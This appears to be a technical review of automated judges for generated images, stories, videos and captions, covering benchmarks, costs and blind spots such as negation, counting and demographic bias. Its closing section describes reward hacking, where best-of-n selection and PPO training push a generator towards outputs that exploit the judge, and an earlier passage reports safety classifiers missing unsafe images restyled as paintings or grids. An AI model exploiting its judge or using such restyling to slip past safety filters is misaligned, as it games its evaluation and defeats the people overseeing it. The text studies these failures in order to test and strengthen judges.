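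The advantage of training on labels can disappear when the images change. Radford and colleagues tested models on seven collections that show ImageNet's classes in unfamiliar ways, such as in sketches or from odd angles. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet made five times as many mistakes on these as on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced this gap in accuracy by up to 75%. Training a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings with ImageNet's labels added 9.2 points on ImageNet, but average accuracy on the seven other collections fell slightly, including drops of 4.7 points on artistic renditions and 2.8 on sketches.

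A supervised classifier could have the same problem when its user switches to a new generator. If all the bad outputs in its training data came from one image model, it may have learned that model's typical flaws. With a contrastive judge, the user would also need to check the threshold, but the judge's descriptions would still apply.

### From photographs to generated images

High accuracy on photographs doesn't guarantee high accuracy on generated images. Most generated images roughly match their prompts, so the judge has to detect smaller faults such as a missing wheel. Generated images also have their own styles and can combine things that rarely appear together in photographs.

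In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) measured how well safety classifiers work on generated images. They labelled about 10,000 images as safe or unsafe, using 11 categories from OpenAI's content policy. Half the images came from the web and half from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated images. They then tested five established classifiers and three generative judges, all from 2023 or earlier.

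Four of the five classifiers use CLIP. NSFW_Detector and MultiHeaded are linear classifiers trained on its embeddings. Q16 compares an image with two descriptions whose embeddings were trained on labelled examples. Stable Diffusion's safety filter uses CLIP to compare an image with a list of 20 sensitive concepts, so it is the closest to an ordinary contrastive judge. The fifth classifier, NudeNet, was trained only on labelled images.

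The table gives F1 as a percentage for detecting sexual images, the category that most of the judges cover.

| Judge | Type | Web images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's filter | CLIP with a list of concepts | 83.3 | 72.7 |
| NSFW_Detector | Supervised, trained on web images | 78.3 | 67.8 |
| NudeNet | Supervised, trained on web images | 65.0 | 59.6 |
| MultiHeaded | Supervised, trained on generated images | 69.2 | 81.5 |
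| InstructBLIP | Generative | 79.6 | 75.7 |
| LLaVA | Generative | 67.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4V | Generative | 86.6 | 82.7 |

Both classifiers trained on web images did worse on generated ones, while the one trained on generated images did better. Stable Diffusion's filter lost almost 11 points, so using CLIP with a list of concepts didn't prevent this drop. F1 also depends on how many of the images are unsafe, so differences of a few points between the two columns mean little.

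Qu and colleagues noticed that the classifiers often missed unsafe content in generated images that looked like paintings or combined several pictures in a grid. To test this, they took 17 unsafe photographs that the classifiers had identified correctly and made versions in the style of an oil painting or split into a grid. The classifiers generally made more mistakes as the style became stronger or the grid larger. A user could test any judge in a similar way by changing the style of outputs whose correct labels are known.

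GPT-4V had the best overall F1, at 70.9. A common low-cost alternative, which flags an image if either Q16 or NudeNet does, reached 66.5 on the categories those two cover. The choice of judge also depends on which kind of mistake matters more. GPT-4V missed 14% of hateful images and wrongly flagged 43% of safe ones, while Q16 missed 31% and wrongly flagged 17%. Q16 had the higher F1 in this category, but a platform whose moderators review every flagged image might still prefer GPT-4V because it misses fewer hateful images.

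### Supervised and generative judges of stories

Two recent benchmarks compare supervised and generative judges of stories. Neither tests CARP, so they don't show how it would rank against those judges.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo et al., 2026) contains pairs of stories that Reddit users wrote for the same prompt, and the judge has to pick the one that received more upvotes. Because older stories had more time to collect votes, the researchers used only pairs in which the newer story had more upvotes. They also balanced the lengths, since readers had preferred the longer story in 65% of pairs.

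The best off-the-shelf generative judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes on 73% of the 2,480 test pairs. Small open models agreed on 56% to 60%. Reward models trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78%, whether they scored each story or answered "A" or "B". Training the model to write out its reasoning first lowered its accuracy to 72%.

More training data didn't make up for poor labels. Fein and colleagues also trained a small model on much larger, less carefully filtered datasets. Its accuracy levelled off at 65% when they dropped the rule about posting times and at 70% when they didn't balance story lengths. In the second case, the model had mostly learned to prefer longer stories.

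The trained judge did much worse on machine-written stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the judge picked the best and worst for each prompt. People preferred the story it rated best only 56.4% of the time. The raters were crowd workers, whose tastes may differ from those of Reddit users, and if they often disagreed with one another, no judge could have done much better. Even so, the 78% isn't a reliable guide to how well the judge would grade machine-written stories.

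Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, introduced StoryRMB, a benchmark in which the judge has to pick the preferred story out of four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best existing model, GPT-4o used as a generative judge, was right 66.3% of the time. This isn't necessarily worse than Claude's 73% on LitBench, where the preferred story has to beat only one other. Existing models did best when the stories differed mainly in fluency and worse when they differed in creativity or characterisation. The researchers' own reward model, trained on about 100,000 pairs, did better than all of them.

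Xia and colleagues also found that existing reward models tend to rate machine-written stories above human-written ones. The benchmark may itself be biased towards stories that language models rank highly, because four such models ranked most of the machine-written stories before people checked the rankings.

A user who wants to predict which story readers will like better should probably start with a trained reward model or a strong generative judge. CARP instead matches stories with complaints that fit them, so someone would have to choose descriptions that stand for overall quality. It also accepts only about 400 words, so it would cut off many of the LitBench stories, which average 550. CARP is more useful when an editor wants to sort many short passages by a specific complaint and has no labels.

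### Generative judges of videos and captions

In their MCU benchmark, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4o judge Minecraft videos in two steps. It first wrote criteria for the task, such as which materials the player should use. It then received every 30th frame of the video and graded six aspects of the play, including progress, efficiency and creativity. The researchers also tried two smaller open models, MiniCPM and JarvisVLA. The table gives their F1 scores for predicting which of two attempts people preferred.

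| Type of task | GPT-4o | JarvisVLA | MiniCPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 100 | 73 | 65 |
| Building | 85 | 62 | 43 |
| Crafting | 62 | 73 | 80 |
| Mining | 73 | 84 | 59 |
| Exploration | 100 | 65 | 53 |
| Average | 84.0 | 71.4 | 60.0 |

All three averaged far higher than MineCLIP's 34.6. But GPT-4o was the weakest of the three at crafting, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the small details involved. The 236 pairs cover five types of task, so each task's score is based on about 47 pairs on average. Even a perfect score on 47 pairs would be consistent with an error rate of up to 6%.

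GPT-4o also came close to human level when it rated single videos. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.78 for progress and 0.63 for creativity, while two players' ratings correlated with each other at 0.83 and 0.69.

VQAScore is a simple generative judge for captions. Its score is the probability that a vision-language model answers "Yes" when asked whether the image shows what the caption describes. The next table compares it with CLIPScore, BEiTScore and EXPERT, a large model trained on human ratings of captions. All the figures come from Gomes and colleagues. The fourth column is the correlation with expert ratings on Flickr8K-Expert, multiplied by 100. The last is accuracy on SugarCrepe, a test in which the judge must choose between a correct caption and a copy with one error.

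| Judge | Parameters (millions) | Billions of operations per caption | Agreement with experts | SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore, ViT-B | 151 | 7 | 52.3 | 77.1 |
| CLIPScore, ViT-L | 428 | 84 | 54.7 | 79.7 |
| BEiTScore, larger version | 675 | 297 | 60.2 | 88.7 |
| VQAScore | 11,460 | 3,742 | 41.0 | 92.0 |
| EXPERT | 13,351 | 9,317 | 56.7 | 89.7 |

VQAScore was the best at detecting single errors, but it agreed with the experts less than even the smallest CLIPScore model did. So one judge can be better for checking facts and another for ranking captions by overall quality. BEiTScore did well on both tests with less than a tenth of VQAScore's computation. It is a good option for captions, but unlike CLIPScore, it has to process every image-caption pair together.

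A larger model isn't always more accurate. On SugarCrepe, GPT-4o chose the correct caption 66.7% of the time, less often than CLIPScore. One possible reason is that a generative judge that grades captions separately can give the correct and incorrect captions the same grade.

### Contrastive and generative judges on the same image pairs

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of judge on 1,000 pairs of generated images, with both images in a pair made from the same prompt. Three professional annotators had compared the images without knowing which model made them, and they agreed with one another about 95% of the time on these pairs. The table shows how often each judge picked the image most annotators preferred.

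| Judge | Type | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Contrastive | 51.0% |
| HPSv2 | Preference-tuned CLIP | 54.7% |
| PickScore | Preference-tuned CLIP | 58.6% |
| HPSv3 | Vision-language model trained on preferences | 60.2% |
| VQAScore with Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Generative, probability of "Yes" | 58.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Generative, picks an image | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Generative, picks an image | 64.1% |
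| GPT-5 | Generative, picks an image | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Generative, picks an image | 74.4% |

CLIPScore was barely better than chance, but the pairs were unusually hard. Before the annotators started, Hu and colleagues had nine generative judges compare each pair twice and discarded the pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. CLIPScore would probably do better on an unfiltered set. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) measured its accuracy at 60.8% on PickScore's test data.

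Qwen2.5-VL-7B was at chance when it had to pick an image, but it reached 58.3% accuracy when VQAScore scored each image separately by the model's probability of answering "Yes". It therefore makes sense to try this scoring method with a small generative judge before paying for a larger one.

A generative judge can also do poorly when it scores each output separately. Kao and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B score one image at a time, and it gave the preferred image the higher score in only 26.5% of pairs. Counting each tie as half correct raised this to 58.0%, so about 63% of the pairs must have been ties. When the same model compared the two images directly, it was right 59.4% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash tied on about half the pairs when it scored images separately, and was right 70.8% of the time when it compared them. A contrastive judge's cosine scores almost never tie, which helps when ranking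 many outputs, but a tiny difference between scores may mean nothing.

Preference-trained models do best on images like those they were trained on. In tests by Kao and colleagues, HPSv3 predicted 74.0% of the choices in its own test data and Gemini 3 Flash 65.6%. On Hu and colleagues' newer images, Gemini led by 70.8% to 59.4%. Hu and colleagues suggest that several of the trained models learned from the outputs of older generators and are less accurate on those of better generators. CLIP similarly lost robustness after training on ImageNet's labels.

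A generative judge can also learn from a few labels without changing its weights. For AutoRubric-T2I, Kao and colleagues took 256 pairs with known preferences and had a language model write criteria that would explain the choices. The judge gives each image a probability of meeting each criterion, and a logistic regression then finds which criteria predict people's choices and how to weight them. The method adds new criteria based on the pairs it still gets wrong and repeats the process. With it, Qwen3-VL-8B reached 62.5% on the newer images when scoring them one at a time, slightly better than its 59.4% in direct comparisons.

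All these judges agree with people less often when both outputs come from the same generator. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 70.4% of these pairs, compared with 79.7% of pairs whose images came from different generators. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 59.1% and 71.0%. A judge good enough to rank several image models may therefore be much less reliable at picking the best of ten images from a single model.

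The evidence is mixed on whether a high benchmark score predicts success at picking the best output. Hu and colleagues had seven generative judges pick the best of eight outputs, and the judges that scored higher on the team's benchmark usually picked better ones. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found no such relationship for small scoring models trained to judge captions and answers. Two of them scored 59.7% and 60.3% on one benchmark, but on another the first was 6.4 points worse at detecting hallucinations and 6.6 points better at judging reasoning. The gain from selection depended mainly on whether the generator's most common answer was already reliable. A small test on the user's own outputs is more informative than a difference of a few points on a leaderboard.

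### Cost and speed

A contrastive judge uses much less compute than a generative one, especially with many descriptions. It needs N + K encoder runs to score N outputs against K descriptions, while a generative judge that answers one question at a time needs N × K runs. With 10,000 stories and 36 descriptions, that is 10,036 runs compared with 360,000, and each run of the generative judge usually takes far more compute. Asking the generative judge several questions at once reduces the number of runs, but the answers may then influence one another.

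The difference matters most when the judge has to score every step of an agent's training. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, compared two ways of measuring a simulated robot's progress. One used CLIP to calculate

score = 0.7 cos(frame, goal) − 0.3 cos(frame, first frame)

so that a frame scores higher if it matches the goal and looks different from the start. The other had a small vision-language model describe the frame, then compared the embeddings of that description and the goal.

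CLIP took about 5 milliseconds per frame and the other method about 2 seconds. On one processor, a million frames would take about 83 minutes with CLIP and 23 days with the other method. Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the score rose as the robot got closer to finishing. It did in 13 of 18 cases with CLIP and in at most 12 with the other method, so the two were about equally accurate. They didn't test a generative judge that gives a verdict directly, which might have been more accurate.

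Running GPT-4V on 1,000 images cost Qu and colleagues about $20 and took 50 minutes. At that rate, a million images would cost about $20,000 and take about 35 days if the model handled them one after another. The model's overall F1 also depended on the wording of the question, at 61 for the simplest prompt and 71 for the best. The researchers therefore used three prompts and took a majority vote, which increases the cost. Prices and speeds have changed since 2024, so a user should measure both on a small batch first.

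Generative judges can still be cheaper than human raters. In Zheng and colleagues' test, grading 30 Minecraft videos with GPT-4o cost about an eighth as much as human grading and took about a fifth of the time.

Users can also combine two judges. If a cheap one picks out the most suspicious 5% of a million images, the expensive one has to check only 50,000, which would cost $1,000 at the price above. The second judge can't recover unsafe images that the first one missed. If the first catches 95% of the unsafe images and the second catches 86% of those, together they catch 82%. The first judge's threshold should therefore be lenient enough to pass on almost every image that might be unsafe to the second judge.

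### Which judge to try first

The table is a starting point for choosing a judge. The labels in its first column are for training, and testing the judge requires additional labels. Where an error would have serious consequences, people should check at least some of any judge's verdicts.

| Labels for training | Number of outputs | Stability of the classes | Cost of an error | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
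| None, or fewer than about 5 per class | Hundreds of thousands or more | Change often | Low | Contrastive judge |
| None | Up to a few thousand | Change often | Moderate | Strong generative judge, comparing outputs in pairs if the aim is to rank them |
| A few hundred preferences | Up to tens of thousands | Change occasionally | Moderate | Generative judge with criteria chosen to fit the labels |
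| Dozens or more per class | Any number | Fixed, with the same generator | Low to moderate | Supervised classifier trained on a contrastive model's embeddings |
| Tens of thousands of preferences | Any number | One lasting standard of quality | Moderate | Reward model trained on the preferences |
| Enough to set a lenient first threshold | Hundreds of thousands or more | Fairly stable | High | Cheap judge first, then a generative judge, then people for the remaining doubtful cases |

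## Testing for errors the judge cannot see

A judge can agree with human raters on most outputs and still miss one kind of error almost every time. If 3% of the images in a validation sample show the wrong number of objects, a judge that can't count loses only about 3 points of agreement. To find such a weakness, the user can take an output and a correct description of it, change one fact in the description, and check which version the judge scores higher. For a picture of a fox chasing a dog, the altered description might be "a dog chasing a fox". The judge's accuracy on that kind of error is the share of pairs in which the correct version scores higher, and guessing would give 50%.

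Both descriptions go with the same output, so the output's style and quality can't explain the result. The wording of the descriptions can, because some judges score the original text above any edited copy. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* controls for this by also testing edits that are harmless and true. One judge in the study scored captions by the probability that a vision-language model assigned to them. It ranked the original above a copy with a planted error at least 93% of the time, but also above a harmlessly edited copy 91% of the time. Its success with the planted errors was therefore weak evidence that it could recognise errors.

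### Why training allows these gaps

During training, a model can rule out most wrong captions by subject alone, so it can usually pick out a caption about a fox and a dog without encoding which animal is chasing the other. Suppose one caption in 1,000 shares its batch with another that has the same words in a different order. A model that ignores word order gives the two equal probability, which adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the loss for that example. Averaged over all examples, this adds only about 0.0007, so training does little to teach the model word order.

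Separate encoders add a difficulty because each must record who is chasing whom without access to the other's input, and the cosine must be able to compare the two records. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) investigated where this process fails in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. They gave CLIP images of two objects, each with two captions, such as "an orange square and a blue triangle" and the same caption with the colours swapped. CLIP chose the correct caption 56%, 51% and 50% of the time on three collections of computer-generated scenes.

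The researchers then trained simple linear classifiers on the embeddings from one encoder at a time to predict an attribute of a particular object. On new combinations, these classifiers were right at least 95% of the time for images and 99% for text. Both embeddings therefore contained the information, but CLIP's cosine similarity didn't reflect it. Multiplying the text embedding by a learned matrix before the comparison raised accuracy on one of the collections from 58% to 95%. The matrix works with stored embeddings and leaves both encoders unchanged, so it is an easy way to repair an existing judge.

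The repair has limits. The image classifiers' accuracy fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% in crowded scenes, so some of the information is missing or hard to extract when there are many objects. The altered model was also slightly worse at classifying pictures of single objects.

Even perfect training on unrelated captions wouldn't help a judge detect some faults. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* gives an idealised example in which the same share of captions, η, is accurate for every image and topic. Accuracy then changes p(t|x) and p(t) by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio, so an ideal contrastive score would be the same for accurate and inaccurate captions on the same topic. Training the model to prefer original captions to copies with an error would separate the scores of accurate and inaccurate captions by ln(η/(1 − η)), or 2.2 if 90% of the originals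 are accurate. The example fits general carelessness better than a wrong colour, because "a blue fence" is true of some pictures and false of others, and an ideal score would therefore penalise it for a picture of a red fence.

### Word order, attributes and relations

ARO and SugarCrepe are widely used collections of altered captions for real photographs. ARO tests attributes, relations and word order. SugarCrepe came later and uses fluent, plausible wrong captions, so that a model can't reject them just for sounding odd. The table gives accuracy as a percentage, as reported by Koishigarina and colleagues. NegCLIP is a version of CLIP trained further using captions with shuffled nouns and adjectives as wrong answers.

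| Test | CLIP | NegCLIP | CLIP with the learned matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, attributes | 63 | 71 | 69 |
| ARO, relations | 63 | 81 | 82 |
| SugarCrepe, something added | 73 | 87 | 81 |
| SugarCrepe, something replaced | 80 | 85 | 82 |
| SugarCrepe, two things swapped | 62 | 75 | 74 |

CLIP did best when the altered caption replaced a word, because a model can detect a wrong word, such as "cat", without interpreting the rest of the sentence. It did worst on swaps, in which both captions contain the same words in a different order.

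The gains from extra training may be smaller than they look. NegCLIP and the matrix in the table were both trained on COCO, which also supplied SugarCrepe's images, and *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) warns that this may leak knowledge into the test. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) describes SugarCrepe as hackable and considers its successor, SugarCrepe++, more trustworthy. SugarCrepe++ adds a second correct caption in different words. According to *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions* (2025), a model passes only if it ranks both correct captions above the wrong one, so favoring one particular wording is not enough.

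Winoground is harder still. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) explains that it gives the model two images and two captions that differ only in word order. Under the strictest scoring, both matching pairs must score higher than both mismatched ones, which random scores would achieve one time in six, or 16.7%. *CompoSET* (2026) reports 7.5% for a small CLIP model and 15.2% for a version of SigLIP 2. A model can score below chance because it fails whenever it favours the same image for both captions.

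Newer models have improved on some errors and hardly at all on others. On ColorSwap, which has the same chance level, the small CLIP model scored 8.7% and the SigLIP 2 model 39.7%. On What's Up, which tests the relative positions of objects, they scored 2.2% and 4.2%. This is a reason for extra care with "left of" and "above" when judging layouts or diagrams. Some failures on Winoground may have other causes, since its pictures can include small or out-of-focus objects.

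### Negation

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) introduces NegBench, a set of 79,000 examples covering photographs, videos and chest X-rays. In one task, the model chooses among four descriptions that differ in what they affirm or deny, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Most CLIP-type models scored at or only slightly above that level, and the best result was 39%.

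On one collection of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct answer stated what a photograph contained, but only 3% of the time when it stated what was absent. This happens because a model that ignores "not" judges a statement by the objects it names. Given a photograph of a dog, it will score the false statement "This image does not include a dog" higher than the true statement "This image does not include a cat."

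Larger models were no better. Alhamoud and colleagues compared versions of CLIP whose image encoders had from 86 million to 632 million parameters, and also tried SigLIP and a newer model, AIMV2. Medical models had the same problem. Accuracy fell by 15.8 points for one model and 33.2 for another when they had to choose whether an X-ray showed a condition or not, rather than which of two conditions it showed.

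One likely cause is that few training captions contain a negation; *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate of at most 0.7%. Alhamoud and colleagues trained CLIP further on millions of synthetic captions with negations, which raised accuracy on the multiple-choice questions by at least 28%. But *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that more data won't be enough, because models trained on negated captions still do worse when a description contains a negation.

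Until a model passes such a test, it is safer to describe what should be visible. "An empty beach" can replace "a beach with no people", with "a crowded beach" as the alternative. Complaints about stories can also describe something missing. CARP's critique "Could use more visual imagery" should match plain passages, but a judge that responded mainly to the words "visual imagery" would pick richly descriptive ones. CARP may handle this correctly because it learned from reviewers who wrote such comments about passages that lacked imagery. An editor can check by scoring the same passage against that critique with and without its descriptive sentences.

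### Counting

Radford and colleagues listed counting among CLIP's weaknesses in 2021, but training an image generator on CLIP's scores can still improve the generator's counting. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a generator this way in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models*, using a method called Mask-GRPO, and its score on counting prompts rose from 49% to 69%. They argue that CLIP can help without counting accurately, because it only has to score images with the right number of objects higher than other images in the same group.

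To support this, they took ten prompts such as "a photo of four giraffes" and generated a correct image for each. They then used CLIP to score each image against the correct number, half that number and double that number. The correct number scored highest all ten times. The average score, measured as CLIP's cosine similarity multiplied by 100, was 35.2 for the correct number, 31.0 for half and 31.7 for double.

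Guessing among three numbers would produce ten correct answers only once in about 59,000 attempts, so CLIP can clearly distinguish quantities to some extent. But with only ten prompts, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 69%. The test was also easy. A generator asked for four giraffes is more likely to draw three or five than two or eight. In the four prompts that asked for two objects, half the number was one, so CLIP could have relied on the difference between a single object and several.

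The test also doesn't match the way training uses the scores. Luo and colleagues kept the image fixed and changed the prompt, but their training method compares different images for the same prompt. A closer test would score pictures of three, four and five giraffes, all with the same background and style, against "a photo of four giraffes". A few dozen such sets would give a much better idea of how far to trust CLIP on numbers.

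Further training can help with counting. Gomes and colleagues tested caption judges on VALSE, which has 6,704 correct captions, each paired with an altered copy. They further trained a multilingual CLIP model on human ratings and on captions in many languages. Its accuracy rose by 6% to 10% on the tests of counting, plurals and whether something is present. It didn't improve when the altered caption named a different action, and its average accuracy over all the English tests was only 69.7%.

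### Text beyond the input limit

An error past the judge's token limit can't affect its score. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* measured this on 22,000 pairs, each containing an original image caption and a copy with an alteration, such as a different colour or number. The captions averaged 150 words, and the CLIP model in the study accepts at most 77 tokens. In 43% of pairs, the change came after the cut-off and left the score the same.

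If a coin toss decided those ties, a judge that got every other pair right would reach only 78.5% accuracy. CLIP would do worse, because many changes within the limit barely affected the score. Only a quarter of the changes lowered the cosine by 0.008 or more. When the cosine is multiplied by 100, a difference of 0.008 gives odds of about 2.2 to 1, so most of the errors would have little influence on a verdict.

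The simplest precaution is to count the tokens before scoring. An evaluator can split a long description into sentences that fit the model's token limit and score each one separately, although a sentence such as "It is red" may need rewriting to make sense alone. The same check applies to long outputs, such as stories scored with CARP.

### Words inside an image

CLIP also learned to recognise writing, since web captions often repeat the words on a sign or product. Text in an image can therefore mislead a judge built on CLIP. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues put a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

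A picture that contains the words of its description may score well even if it shows little else that was asked for. A generator trained on the scores could learn to exploit this. To test the judge for this error, the user can add the description as a caption or sign to pictures that don't match it, then count how many now pass. Adding unrelated words of the same size to the same pictures shows whether the meaning of the text matters or just its presence.

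### Unfamiliar languages and cultures

A judge that works well in English may be much less reliable in other languages. Gomes and colleagues tested their multilingual judge on MaRVL, a collection of images and captions from several cultures. They compared scoring the original captions with scoring English translations using an English-only model. The table gives accuracy on the harder of their two tests.

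| Language | Scored directly | Translated into English |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 86.0 | 79.1 |
| Indonesian | 83.3 | 81.2 |
| Mandarin | 81.3 | 79.9 |
| Tamil | 77.5 | 85.3 |
| Swahili | 65.3 | 70.1 |

Translation helped with Tamil and Swahili, which the researchers think were rare in the multilingual model's training data. Each MaRVL caption describes two images together, but the judge scores one image at a time, so the accuracy figures may be unreliable. The comparison is still a reason to try both translation and the multilingual model when a language is rare in the training data.

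Cultural content can cause problems in English as well. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) compared CLIPScore with human quality ratings of images depicting different countries. Over five steps of editing by image models, human ratings fell by 44.2% on average, while CLIPScore rose slightly, from 3.0 to 3.2 on the study's scale. The correlation between the two was 0.42. Part of the gap is expected because CLIPScore doesn't measure quality, but anyone who relied on it alone would have concluded that the editing had helped.

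### Demographic bias

The wording of web captions can also make a judge treat groups of people differently. If captions usually call a male sheriff "a sheriff" and a female one "a female sheriff", even an ideal contrastive score for "a sheriff" would favour pictures of men, because that description is relatively more common with them.

*DebFilter* (2026) reports a similar pattern for generated images. Images that its method had changed to show women got higher CLIPScores with a description such as "A female sheriff" than with a neutral description, while images of men tended to score higher with the neutral description. These results compare two descriptions of the same image. To find out whether a judge disadvantages women, a user would need to compare scores for images of men and women using the same neutral description.

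An image search comes closer to that comparison. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers removed gendered words from captions, then used the edited captions to search a collection of photographs with CLIP. On average, about 6.4 of the top 10 results showed men. If the collection contained more men than women, some of that imbalance would have come from the photographs rather than from CLIP.

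*From Global to Local* (2025) gives a measure that can take this into account. For each group a, let p(a) be its share of the top k results and q(a) the share it should have. The measure is

MaxSkew@k = maxₐ ln [ p(a) / q(a) ]

With 64% men and a target of 50%, the measure is ln(0.64/0.50), or 0.25. If the collection is 60% men and the user takes that as the target, the measure falls to 0.06. A value of 0 means every group has its target share. The same study checks how often the correct caption for a picture ranks near the top for each group, which can reveal a judge that is less accurate for some people.

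The most useful comparison for a pass-or-fail judge is the pass rate. The user can collect pictures of the same scenes with people of different apparent genders, ages or skin colours, and score them against descriptions that don't mention these traits. If human raters think the pictures match the descriptions equally well, the judge should pass each group at about the same rate.

### CARP's confusion of violence with humour

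Less is known about bias in judges of stories. In *Robust Preference Learning for Storytelling via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues (2022) used CARP's scores to train a story generator. They mention that in preliminary experiments the model often confused extreme acts of violence with humour. They give no examples or error rate, and "the model" could mean CARP or the generator. Either way, CARP's humour score needs checking before anyone uses it on violent stories.

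The cause is hard to establish because the training data isn't public. For example, reviewers might joke about exaggerated violence, but outsiders can't read the reviews to check. Matiana and colleagues left control of the dataset with its hosts, and Castricato and colleagues acknowledge that they can't properly explore the biases that CARP undoubtedly has.

Someone with access to CARP can still test its behaviour without the reviews. An editor could collect 50 violent passages that readers don't find funny and 50 that are equally grim but contain no violence, then compare their scores for "This is really funny". If the violent passages score higher, that critique is unreliable for violent stories. The editor can test other critiques by altering a passage and checking whether its score changes as expected. For example, padding a brisk passage with repetition should raise its score for "This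 kind of drags on".

### A test set for one use

Suppose a publisher wants a contrastive judge to check illustrations for a children's book. The test should use pictures from the generator the publisher will use, with descriptions written by someone who has looked at the pictures. The table shows one possible set of changes.

| What the test covers | Correct description | Altered description |
|---|---|---|
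| Roles | "a fox chasing a dog" | "a dog chasing a fox" |
| Attributes | "a black cat and a white rabbit" | "a white cat and a black rabbit" |
| Position | "an owl above a lantern" | "an owl below a lantern" |
| Number | "three mice at a table" | "four mice at a table" |
| Absence | "a boat with no sail" | "a boat with a sail" |
| Late detail | A full page description | The same text with one fact changed in the last sentence |
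| Rewording, as a control | "a fox chasing a dog" | "a fox running after a dog" |

The correct version should nearly always win in the first six rows. In the last row, both descriptions are correct, so a consistent preference for either would suggest that wording affects the results. The publisher can also add pictures with misleading signs to test the effect of visible text, and matched pictures of different children to test for bias.

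Fifty pairs for each kind of change are enough to find serious weaknesses. A judge that guesses would get about 25 right and would be unlikely to get 33 or more. If a judge gets 45 right, its true accuracy is probably between 78% and 97%. Ties should count as half correct, and the publisher should also record how many there are, since many exact ties may mean that the text is too long.

The publisher should then apply the judge's actual pass rule to both descriptions. A correct description with a cosine of 0.310 scores higher than an altered one with 0.309, but a threshold of 0.30 would pass both. The share of altered descriptions that pass shows how often the error would pass the judge in practice.

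If the judge fails on only one or two kinds of error, the publisher can use another tool for those and keep the judge for the rest. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, for instance, used an object detector to check the number, colour and relative position of objects in generated images. The detector needs its own test on the same pictures, because drawings of mice in waistcoats may be as rare in its training data as they are in CLIP's.

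## Training a generator on the judge's scores and then grading it

A contrastive judge can agree with people about almost all ordinary outputs and still be wrong about most of the outputs that get its highest scores. Using the judge to pick the best of many outputs, or to train a generator, produces mostly those high-scoring outputs. Agreement with people on a random sample is therefore a poor guide to the judge's accuracy after selection or training.

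### How selection favours the judge's mistakes

Suppose a user asks an image generator for a fox riding a bicycle. Of its pictures, 20% are good and the judge scores them 0.30, while 79% are bad and score 0.25. The other 1% are also bad, showing only a sign with the words "a fox riding a bicycle", but they score 0.35 because the judge responds to writing. A random good picture outscores a random bad one about 99% of the time.

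The user then generates n pictures and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. The kept picture is good only if the batch contains at least one good picture and no sign, which has probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.79ⁿ.

| Pictures generated | Average score of the kept picture | Kept picture is good | Kept picture is a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.261 | 20% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.282 | 57% | 4% |
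| 16 | 0.306 | 83% | 15% |
| 100 | 0.332 | 37% | 63% |
| 500 | 0.350 | 1% | 99% |

Up to about 14 pictures, a larger batch helps because it is more likely to include a good one. After that, adding pictures mainly makes a sign more likely. The average score rises throughout the table, so the user can't tell from the scores when quality starts to fall. This is over-optimisation, which many papers call reward hacking. If the user had checked 100 random pictures beforehand, they would have found one sign on average, and might well have ignored it.

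High scores exaggerate quality even when no output exploits a flaw like this. Suppose the score is the true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. Half of the highest-scoring output's lead over the mean score is then error, on average. With ten outputs, the highest-scoring one scores about 2.2 standard deviations of quality above the mean but is only about 1.1 standard deviations better. It is still a better choice than a random output.

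Training can do more damage than best-of-n, which can only pick from what the generator already produces. Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, so a trick that appeared once in 100 pictures can become the generator's usual output. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimisation moves a model towards outputs that were rare in the judge's training data. The judge's scores are least reliable on those outputs, and superficial features can determine them.

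### CARP as the reward for a story generator

Castricato and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained story generators on CARP's scores. They first trained a 750-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on five-sentence stories about everyday events. They then trained a separate copy for each criterion, such as having a good main character.

In each attempt, the generator received the first five tokens of a story and wrote up to 60 more. The reward was CARP's score for how well the continuation matched the criterion, minus a penalty for drifting from the original model's word probabilities. The proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm then adjusted the generator's last two layers to make high-reward continuations more likely. The 20,000 training steps took about an hour on one A100 processor.

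For some criteria, the generator exploited CARP's scores and its writing collapsed, while for others it learned nothing. The researchers blame CARP's many middling scores, which gave PPO little information about which continuation was better. They wanted a judge that separated the criteria more sharply.

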